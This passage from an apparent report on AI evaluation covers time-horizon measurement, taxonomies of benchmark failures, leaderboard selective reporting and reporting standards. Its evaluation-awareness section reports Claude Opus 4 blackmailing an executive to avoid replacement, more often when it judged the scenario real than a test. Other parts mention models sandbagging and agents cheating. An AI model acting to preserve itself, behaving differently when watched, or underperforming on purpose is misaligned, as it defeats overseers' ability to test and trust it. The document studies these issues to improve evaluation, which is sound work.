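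To calculate it, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

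log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the task's length in human time. The horizon is the length at which *p* is 50%. If β is 0.7, each halving of the length raises the log-odds of success by 0.7. Going from 50% to 80% requires a rise of 1.39, or about two halvings, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes.

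The human times are less certain than the curve makes them look. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically has about four attempts per task, and that 29% of the 228 tasks use an expert's estimate instead of measured times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons with different assumptions. Accounting for people who failed made the horizons 28–47% longer, presumably because the difficult tasks would have taken those people longer still. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that changes all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their rate of growth. The growth rate could be wrong if stronger people worked on the harder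 tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from the models' results and found that it hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 can therefore take much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

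The growth has also sped up. METR originally found a doubling about every seven months, and METR (2026) confirmed that trend in January with a larger set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

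The November update also says these abilities are getting harder to measure. Most tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR more than doubled the number of longer tasks in its January update, from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks also take longer to baseline, since four attempts at a 27-hour task take 108 hours of specialists' time, and some of those specialists will fail. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them, so their results no longer show how much better a model could do.

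Much research also has no answer that a program can check, so METR added tasks that need judgement and had people assess some of the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do every kind of research task that takes a person 27 hours.

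A three-day time horizon also doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for three days. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, and the people it times are new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows a company's code and customers would finish many of the same tasks sooner, and much of that person's work depends on conversations that no task description includes. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

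### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness could distort tests of a model's propensities, and evaluators have several ways to look for it.

- They search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test".
- They show the model a record of a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use.
- They train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect recognition from the numbers inside the model as it works.

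Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) used the second method in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, with 1,000 prompts and conversations from 61 datasets. Given one record from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for people was 92%. Models from 2025 could therefore often tell the difference when asked, but this doesn't mean that they thought about it unprompted or acted on it.

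In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. They gave models a fictional office job in which they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the beliefs may not have caused the difference. In some runs, more careful reasoning might have led the model both to notice that the scenario was artificial and to decide against blackmail.

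An experiment can separate these explanations by directly changing a model's recognition of tests. When testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025, Anthropic dampened internal patterns it had linked to recognising tests, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Researchers also need to dampen unrelated patterns for comparison, because any interference might make a model behave worse.

A model may recognise a test without saying so. Suppose a model recognises 40% of its tests but mentions this in only a quarter of those cases. If the evaluator discards the 10% of records that contain such remarks, the model will still have recognised the test in a third of the remaining records. A developer could also train a model to stop making these remarks without changing its ability to recognise tests.

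Some models now write so little reasoning before answering that evaluators have hardly anything to search for mentions of testing. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 reasoning tokens per answer at its highest setting and 14 at its lowest. An evaluator who found no mention of testing in 14 tokens would have learned almost nothing, though the questions were simple and a model would write more on a long task.

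She can make it harder for the model to recognise a test by building test items from real users' requests, with their permission. She can also check whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in logs of its ordinary use. These methods work well for common behaviour, such as leaving liability caps out of contract summaries, but less well for rare and dangerous behaviour. The logs may contain no examples of it, and the scenarios she invents to provoke it are the most likely to look like tests.

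## Classifications of what goes wrong in evaluations

A wrong answer key, a leaked question, a careless judge, a lucky prompt or a model that recognises the test could each mislead the contract company's evaluator. Several groups of researchers have sorted such failures into categories. A good classification would help her look for problems she hadn't thought of and work out who could fix them. But researchers built the main classifications for different purposes, so the same mistake can fall into different categories.

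### Inside one benchmark, or beyond it

The broadest scheme comes from *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 107 critical papers from computer vision, translation, recommender systems and other parts of machine learning. The paper distinguishes a task, such as classifying images, from a "learning problem", which is one dataset with one metric. A failure is internal if it makes the result wrong even for that dataset and metric. It is external if the result is right but doesn't carry over to the task or to other datasets.

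| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal: differing implementations | One program for a learning algorithm earned nearly 2,000 points on a simulated running task, and another program for the same algorithm earned 500 |
| Internal: errors in building the test | 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training images |
| Internal: overfitting to a reused test | Researchers keep choosing methods by their scores on the same questions |
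| Internal: weak baselines | In information retrieval, a method from 2004 beat every neural method up to 2019 |
| External: misaligned metric | An automatic translation score ranks systems differently from human judges |
| External: misleading comparison with people | Competitions mark translations one sentence at a time, which hides mistakes that only the context reveals |
| External: misaligned dataset | A model that was supposed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays looked for the chest drains that doctors use to treat them |

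Some of these external failures are failures of construct validity, as defined earlier. For instance, the X-ray model's score partly measured its ability to spot chest drains.

Internal and external errors can be hard to tell apart. Liao and colleagues count a mislabelled image as an internal error but an image that annotators reasonably label in different ways as an external one, so an auditor who disagrees with a label may not know which kind of error she has found.

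A classification can also include failures that are uncommon. Liao and colleagues report that researchers had reused ImageNet, MNIST and the tests from more than 100 online competitions for years with little or no overfitting. The scheme predates chatbots, so it has no category for prompts, scaffolds or evaluation awareness.

### Leakage in science that uses machine learning

Scientists in many fields train a model on past data and treat its accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim, for example that civil wars are predictable. Leakage occurs when the model gets information in training that it shouldn't have, which makes it look more accurate than it is. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) divides leakage into eight types in three groups.

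- The researchers don't cleanly separate the training data from the test data. They may have no test set, process both sets together, use both to choose the model's inputs, or leave duplicates in both.
- The model uses an illegitimate input, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs when it is supposed to predict high blood pressure.
- The test data don't represent the cases that the claim is about. They may come from an earlier period than the training data, include the same patients, or be a biased sample.

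Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on their website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research contributed 156 of these, nearly a quarter. The total doesn't show how common leakage is, because the list contains only reviews that found errors. Where the list gives the number of papers examined, the affected share ranges from 15% in one review of neuroimaging to 100% in two small reviews.

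In their own case study, Kapoor and Narayanan examined political scientists' claims that complex models predicted the outbreak of civil war far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), describes a systematic search that led to 12 papers whose results they could check. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models.

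One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so the filled-in values could carry information from one set to the other. Two more teams misused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. The fourth used proxies for the outcome as model inputs. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four cases.

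Rerunning the original code on the original data would have produced the same inflated results, so the four papers were reproducible by the definition used here. Kapoor and Narayanan reject that definition as too narrow and count any error that changes a paper's findings as a reproducibility failure.

Their scheme covers leakage in much more detail than Liao and colleagues do, but it covers no other kind of failure. A study can keep its training and test data fully separate and still use a weak baseline or the wrong metric.

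### Questionable practices and fraud

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) classifies questionable research practices, with an emphasis on tests of language models. The idea comes from psychology and refers to bad practice that falls short of fraud. Such practices usually exploit one of the many free choices in an analysis. The paper lists 44 of them, most in three families.

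**Contamination** is any influence of the test on the model's development, including the leaked questions discussed earlier.

**Cherrypicking** means choosing favourable conditions after seeing results, or giving competitors unfavourable ones. At the launch of Gemini, Google compared its model's score on GSM8K, based on a majority vote over 32 answers to each problem, with a GPT-4 score obtained by a simpler method. A researcher trained the same image classifier from 10,000 random starting points, and the best run's 1.82% gain was purely luck.

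**Misreporting** includes leaving out margins of error, understating a model's size and presenting a narrow test as proof of a general ability.

The rest are "amplifiers", such as continuing to use a test with known errors, and ten practices that stop outsiders from checking a result, such as uploading empty files to satisfy a journal's demand for code.

Leech and colleagues mark 26 of the 44 practices as plausibly accidental. This is useful to evaluators, who can commit them unintentionally, but outsiders can rarely observe intent. The line between bad practice and fraud is also less clear than the definition suggests. Leech and colleagues include fabricated results only "for completeness", but they class obtaining a private test's answers as merely questionable, though many people would call that cheating.

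Leech and colleagues acknowledge that the list does not estimate how common or harmful each practice is. They cite ImageNet as an example of a whole field slowly training on one test, whereas Liao and colleagues cite it as a test that survived years of reuse. Both agree that reusing a test carries this risk, but only measurements can show how much it affects scores.

### Publishing the best of many scores

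A dispute about selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, is unusually well documented. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The software gives each model a strength π, such that model *i* beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*), and converts the strengths into points. A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

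*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. In a sample of contests from early 2025, they found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A company could test many variants under false names, then release the one with the best score and leave the other scores unpublished.

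Publishing only the highest score of *n* variants would inflate that score even if all the variants were identical, through the same winner's curse that affects any leaderboard. After *v* votes, the score of a model that wins about half its contests has a standard error of roughly 347/√*v* points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000. The average inflation is that error multiplied by the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution.

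| Identical variants tested | Multiplier | Inflation, 1,000 votes each | Inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The leaderboard's operator, Arena, replied correctly that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can discard the lower score can still use that noise to get a higher published score.

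Real variants also differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The winner will score about 46 points above the average variant, of which about 35 are a real advantage with Arena's voters and 11 are luck.

The two sides disagreed mainly about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper reports two simulated gains, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. The first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second about 27. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on the spread the researchers assumed. Arena simulated identical variants and found an inflation of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

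Arena also argued that new votes soon reduce the inflation that comes from luck. If a model had 1,000 votes before release and gets 2,000 afterwards, two-thirds of the inflation disappears. Testing several variants also gives a provider a real advantage, but Arena says that any provider may do this and considers helping companies find their best model part of a benchmark's job.

Arena is right that luck adds little to the score of a model with many fresh votes. Its defence of the real advantage is weaker, because pleasing Arena's voters isn't the same as being useful. Meta, for example, had submitted a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to people. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. He also points out that Arena's reply to the paper doesn't address the unpublished scores. Without them, readers can't tell whether a company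 got its score with one model or after 27 attempts.

The operator has since changed its rules. LMArena, as it was then called, promised in its *Leaderboard Policy* to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, extends a similar label to every model tested anonymously before release. This addresses the effect of luck on scores, but developers may still test several variants, and Arena still shares those results only with the developer.

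Singh and colleagues also object to how the leaderboard's data is distributed. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with public weights shared 29.7%. When they trained a small model partly on Arena data, its win rate against another model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, but its MMLU score didn't improve. Arena objects that an LLM judge, not people, decides which model wins on ArenaHard. The experiment is fair evidence that a developer can train a model for the kind of question Arena users ask, but weak evidence of how many points this adds on the leaderboard.

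### Newer schemes for safety tests and agents

Some newer classifications pair each failure with a fix, as the Agentic Benchmark Checklist does for agent benchmarks. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) ask how a benchmark could mislead someone deciding whether to use a model. While reading the documentation of 26 benchmarks, they collected 57 failure modes and 196 ways to reduce them, and sorted the failures by what they damage.

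- Correctness: a language model wrote the questions, which may favour that model.
- Consistency: the scorer performs poorly.
- Comprehensiveness: the task is too broad for any set of questions to cover.
- Intelligibility: the results come without a margin of error.
- Longevity: developers can run the test as often as they like.

Each failure has a severity and a likelihood between 0 and 1, and its risk is the product of the two. Letting developers run a benchmark an unlimited number of times has a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. The makers of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restrict how often developers can run it, which cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24. AILuminate therefore earns 0.56 points, the amount by which the risk falls.

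Rescaled to 0–100, the longevity scores were 75 for AILuminate, 5 for GPQA and 0 for BBQ. These scores are less precise than they look because experts estimated every severity and likelihood. Some of those experts also helped make AILuminate, which came first overall. Keeping a test secret also raises its longevity score, but makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies the tests themselves instead of their failures. It describes 40 benchmarks by ten kinds of risk and six features of method, such as how realistic the environment is and whether the test also measures usefulness. Evaluators can use this to spot gaps, such as how few of the tests look at risks that come from the agent itself rather than from a malicious user or website.

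Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.10. *W* is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. The four benchmarks cover three different risks, and an agent that resists hidden instructions on a website may still obey a criminal user. A buyer therefore can't use any one of them as a general measure of safety.

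Ulurmak and Kurban sort 373 studies of language models into eight streams and connect failures of testing with failures of training. They argue that in both cases developers push up a number that stands in for what they want, until it no longer tracks what they want. They borrow four possible mechanisms for this from earlier work on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Picking the luckiest of 27 scores would be an example of the "regressional" mechanism. They warn that symptoms alone aren't enough to identify a mechanism, so an evaluator who sees an inflated score still has to find out what inflated it.

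### Six failures in four schemes

The makers of these schemes didn't classify one another's examples, so some of the placements below take judgement.

| Failure | Liao and colleagues | Kapoor and Narayanan | Leech and colleagues | McGregor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | Internal: test construction | No clean separation | Contamination | Longevity |
| Repeated tuning on the same test | Internal: reused test | No clean separation | Contamination | Longevity |
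| Wrong answer key | Internal, or external if annotators disagree | Not covered | Amplifier | Correctness |
| One run with no margin of error | Internal: test size | Not covered | Misreporting | Intelligibility |
| Narrow test presented as general ability | External | Unrepresentative test data | Misreporting | Comprehensiveness |
| LLM judge that is often wrong | External: metric | Not covered | No entry | Consistency |

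Many of the disagreements between the schemes are about who is responsible. When a model has seen the test questions in training, Liao and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the data, Leech and colleagues as something the developer did, and McGregor and colleagues as a risk that the benchmark's makers could have reduced. All three can be right, so an evaluator who used only one scheme might ask the developer to clean its training data but never think of keeping some questions private.

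McGregor and colleagues put poor scorers under consistency, which could mislead readers because a scorer can be consistently wrong. Their categories also overlap. They use a developer's access to the scoring model as an example of a correctness failure and later discuss it under longevity.

### Do people agree on the categories?

Nobody appears to have asked independent coders to sort the same set of failures using Liao's, Kapoor and Narayanan's or Leech's categories. Ulurmak and Kurban leave independent duplicate screening of their studies to future updates. McGregor and colleagues tested agreement on a different question, by having five people separately judge which of the 196 repairs the BBQ benchmark's developers had adopted. All five agreed on 117, and the overall kappa was 0.53, which indicates moderate agreement.

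The closest evidence comes from schemes that classify agents' mistakes rather than evaluators'. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 records of unsafe behaviour. They matched the final labels 80–88% of the time on the source of the risk and the harm it could do, but only 67.3% of the time on how the agent had failed. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two language models labelled failures in six environments. Their agreement (kappa) on the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, and was lower in the two environments with more complicated categories. These kappas cover only failures that both models had independently identified, so agreement on finding and classifying failures together would be lower.

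*AgentRx* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement among three annotators on 30 records. Annotators give each run only one label, for the step where it went decisively wrong, and use yes-or-no questions to separate similar categories. For example, they ask whether the agent's plan was correct before deciding whether it planned badly or failed to follow its plan. A scheme for evaluation failures could use the same method, but a single label would hide some problems, such as when a leaked question also has a wrong answer key and needs two repairs.

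### Has any classification prevented errors?

No study has shown that evaluators who use one of these schemes make fewer mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to making the claim. They designed "model info sheets", forms on which researchers must justify the absence of each type of leakage. They report that the sheets would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers, but they already knew what those errors were. Researchers who don't realise that their work has leakage may confidently answer that it has none, and a reader can check their answers only by rerunning the code.

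McGregor and colleagues tested whether benchmarks with better longevity scores take longer to saturate. The private version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, had a high longevity score and lasted longer than the others, but they had only seven benchmarks and drew no conclusion. They also found no significant relationship between their scores and those from *BetterBench*, an earlier audit of benchmark quality. Because the two scales reward different things, this isn't evidence against either, but both still lack outside support.

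There is better evidence that these classifications help people detect faults than that they help prevent them. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist paper applied its checklist to CVE-Bench, and found and repaired faults that had raised scores considerably. However, experts in such faults did that work, and other people using the checklist might find fewer.

Experience in other fields suggests that publishing a list of known errors isn't enough. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a comparison of physiology and pharmacology papers from 2007–2010 and 2012–2015 that found many statistical errors in both periods and little sign of improvement. A conference could test whether a classification of errors works better in AI by giving it to a random half of the teams that submit benchmarks, then having auditors count the errors without knowing which teams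 received it.

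## Reporting standards and official requirements

An auditor can find a leaked question, careless grading or a prompt that happened to raise the score only if the evaluator kept a record of the test and shares it. Researchers have proposed standards for such records for years, and governments have recently begun to do the same. Most standards are voluntary, and few published scores come with enough detail for someone else to rerun the test.

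### What a reader needs

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep run details, such as the model version and settings, and full logs of both the tested model and any LLM judge. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, adds the purpose of the test, its uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. All of these, plus the results on each item, make up a reasonable minimum record.

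| Entry | What it can help a reader detect |
|---|---|
| Model version | The company now sells a different model under the same name |
| Provider | The host cut answers short or ignored the effort setting |
| Prompts, including the judge's | The wording gives away an answer or suits only one of the models |
| Settings, tools and budget | Two scores come from unequal conditions |
| Code version | A scoring bug affected some results but not others |
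| Item-level scores | Weak models pass an item that strong ones fail, so its answer key may be wrong |
| Full logs | The agent cheated, or a server crashed |
| Uncertainty | Chance could explain the gap between two models |
| The evaluator's interests | The evaluator sells the model or a rival benchmark |

Suppose two laboratories test the same model on the hundred contracts, and the first reports 87% and the second 79%. Each contract has a checklist of ten terms, so the gap is 80 of the 1,000 terms. The averages alone can't explain it, but the item-level scores show that most of the gap comes from 12 long contracts. The second laboratory's logs show that the model never received the last pages of those contracts, and the provider entry identifies the host that cut them off. Other people who used that host can then check their own results.

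The International Network also advises labelling each run as debugging, development or final, and recording settings the evaluator tried and discarded. Without these labels, a reader can't tell whether the published run was the only final run or the best of ten.

### Checklists, cards and other proposals

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Authors had to say whether they had described their data, stated the number of runs and shared their code, among other things. REFORMS, published in 2024 by 19 researchers including Kapoor and Narayanan, is a similar checklist for science that uses machine learning. Its 32 questions cover the whole study, from the scientific claim to the risk of leakage.

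Forms like these take time to fill in and often repeat what the authors have already written elsewhere. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) therefore built software that collects existing records from leaderboards, benchmark papers and public databases, and combines them on one page for each model or benchmark. To decide what the cards should contain, they extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

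A card shows whether somebody could rerun the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports give a different score. It also spells out what vague claims refer to. For example, GPT-5's score of 99.4% "on MATH" is its accuracy, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis, on part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the test. Comparing it with a score on the full MATH test would mean comparing results on different sets of questions. The cards point out missing information but don't give grades or pass marks.

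*Evaluation Cards* focuses on how people report a score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, an April 2026 proposal, calls for evaluators to also publish the data behind the score, including each item, the test conditions, the model's response and the marks it received. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

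One of their analyses revealed a pattern that total scores alone would have hidden. It used about 1,000 puzzles meant to test basic deduction, taken from an older benchmark called bAbI. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the puzzles by which models tended to solve them. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models' success therefore seems to have depended partly on which animals they tended to name, not just on deduction.

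**Preregistration** means committing to a plan before seeing the results. In the International Network's version, evaluators write and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they get access to the model. If a developer had to name its 20 benchmarks in advance, readers would notice if it published only the one on which its model scored highest. But a developer could still run the tests privately and then preregister only those that went well, so preregistration works best when the evaluator has had no earlier access to the model. The International Network calls it best practice in its glossary but doesn't include it in its step-by-step instructions.

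**STREAM** is a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues for developers' reports on tests for dangerous capabilities. It began with chemical and biological benchmarks and includes a three-page template. Developers who follow it explain how the test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model compared with people or other baselines, and what they concluded about the risk. The comparison and conclusion are especially important because a score of 60% on questions about viruses means little to a reader who doesn't know whether experts score 30% or 90%, or what score would have made the developer delay the release.

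### Guidance from governments

In January 2026, CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics, which the section "How uncertain a score is" explains. The comment period for the 800-2 draft ended on 31 March. The International Network was still citing the draft in July, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version since.

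NIST has meanwhile started on other kinds of evaluation. In August it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method that helps organisations design tests for their own needs. In November it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI presumably stands for superintelligence. That document is open for comments until 22 February 2027.

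The International Network completed its own best-practice document in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. Besides the minimum record, it recommends reporting uncertainty, whether the model's safeguards were on, and any model output that describes the situation as a possible test.

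The International Network's document does not cover test design, the interpretation of results, red-teaming, propensity tests or user studies. It also excludes agent tests, although the Network considers much of the advice relevant to them. The document therefore helps evaluators report a benchmark score well but gives them little help with scaffolds or agents that cheat. AISI expects the members' next guidance to focus on agents.

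### The EU Code of Practice

The most demanding official text is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which sets out how developers can show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Appendix 3.1, developers must evaluate these models with "high scientific and technical rigour", a standard that has three parts.

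| Part | Definition | Evidence a developer could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" | Large samples, enough statistical power, no test data in training, close inspection of logs |
| External validity | Results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment" | An account of how the test differs from real use |
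| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | An independent rerun, or secure release of the data and code to the EU's AI Office |

Construct validity isn't one of the three requirements. A developer could measure refusals accurately and reproducibly, then describe the result as "harmlessness". The external validity requirement addresses part of this problem, because a refusal rate is a poor proxy for the harm a chatbot does to patients. But it doesn't require the developer to define harmlessness, so the security team and the clinicians in the earlier example could still use the word to mean different things.

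**Appendix 3.2** covers elicitation. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a test understates what a model can do, whether because the evaluators didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed. The appendix sets two minimum standards:

- Evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are testing.
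- The test must match the way people are expected to use the model, including its scaffold and tools.

These requirements can change a result considerably. In AISI's hacking tests, the best models could complete much longer tasks with a larger token budget. A developer that tested only with the smaller budget would not meet the standard if the relevant criminals could afford the larger one.

Before releasing a model, the developer must send the AI Office a report that covers the tasks, scoring, elicitation and results of each relevant evaluation. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are enough to understand what a test looks like but too few to reliably find rare problems. If an agent cheated in 5% of its runs, five random runs would include a case of cheating only 23% of the time. The AI Office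 would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Developers must also let qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is about as safe as an existing one or they can't find anyone suitable. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Developers must keep their documentation for at least 10 years after release. Under the Code, regulators get far more of this record than the public does, because developers only have to publish a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

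The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, binds only the companies that sign it. The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company meets these obligations, and companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet them but can show this in other ways.

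### Do people follow the standards?

The broadest evidence comes from Reuel and colleagues, who applied their cards to about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the unique combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting from a minimal list for rerunning the test. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The outside evaluators had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers 0.0%.

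These figures probably exaggerate how much developers leave out. The basic fields are temperature and the maximum length of an answer, and some models don't let users set a temperature. A developer may also have stated its settings in a footnote that wasn't entered in the database. The 0.0% is therefore better evidence that developers don't publish settings in a standard form than that they don't publish them at all. But the list of basic fields is also lenient, because a result can pass without reporting the prompt or the effort level.

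The cards' figure for benchmark documentation is even less certain. The median benchmark had 3 of the 28 desired fields filled in (10.7%). But the software had found a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so it probably had no description to read for the median one. The field for a preregistration link was empty for every benchmark. This suggests that preregistration is rare, although few benchmark makers would have known that anyone wanted such a link.

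Reports are also hard to check against one another. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since Reuel and colleagues used the same threshold for all tests, and 5% of a 30-question mathematics contest is less than two questions. Even so, two scores for a model may well disagree, and readers usually won't have the settings that would explain why.

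None of this shows whether a checklist would help. At NeurIPS, the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019, when the checklist began. But that year the conference also introduced a policy encouraging authors to submit code, so the checklist may not have caused the increase. Code sharing is also easy to count, but authors could do it without improving their experiments. Reuel and colleagues report that people have historically made little use of forms for documenting AI systems, so the researchers collect the information automatically.

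People outside the AI Office can't easily measure compliance with the EU Code, because companies send their full reports only to that office. An outsider can check whether a company published a summary, but not whether its 20 pages of results included the five random samples.

### Openness, cost and changing methods

Publishing test items can contaminate later models. ISED advises evaluators to hold back a large proportion of their items, because a developer can use even a partial release to generate similar training questions. The item-level proposal replies that developers can remove test items from their training data more easily if they know what the items are. This helps only with developers who want to remove them. The proposal's other suggestions are more convincing: keeping some items private, giving access only to people with verified identities, or publishing everything after a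 fixed delay.

Waiting to publish a test until it is retired avoids contamination, but a question about how to make a pathogen spread more easily will be just as dangerous in five years. For tests with dangerous content, ISED recommends telling the public how experts wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples, and giving the details only to trusted institutions. Developers may also need to know which attacks worked so that they can fix the model. The public then has to trust the institutions to notice a bad answer key, so at least one of them should be independent of both the developer and the test's makers.

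Another objection is that small evaluators can't afford all these practices. The International Network leaves open which ones they should put first. According to AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, suggests that they start with the decision their results will inform, run a cheap test to see whether there is anything to investigate, and state the limits of their work. The EU Code lets smaller companies shorten their reports and ask the AI Office for help.

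Cost is a weak excuse for not keeping a record, though, because the evaluator has already paid for the model's answers and standard software can save them along with the settings. The item-level researchers acknowledge that converting, checking and uploading the data takes work, and somebody has to maintain a shared archive. Repeated runs and human checks of an LLM judge cost much more. An evaluator with little money would usually do better to run one benchmark and publish its item-level results than to run five and publish only the averages.

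Fixed rules can also become outdated. ISED warns that rigid requirements may encourage gaming or discourage better methods. To avoid this, the EU Code requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond current best practice. Developers must therefore keep up with new methods, but they and the AI Office may disagree about what the state of the art is. NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework leaves even more decisions to each organisation, which makes tests easier to adapt but results harder to compare.

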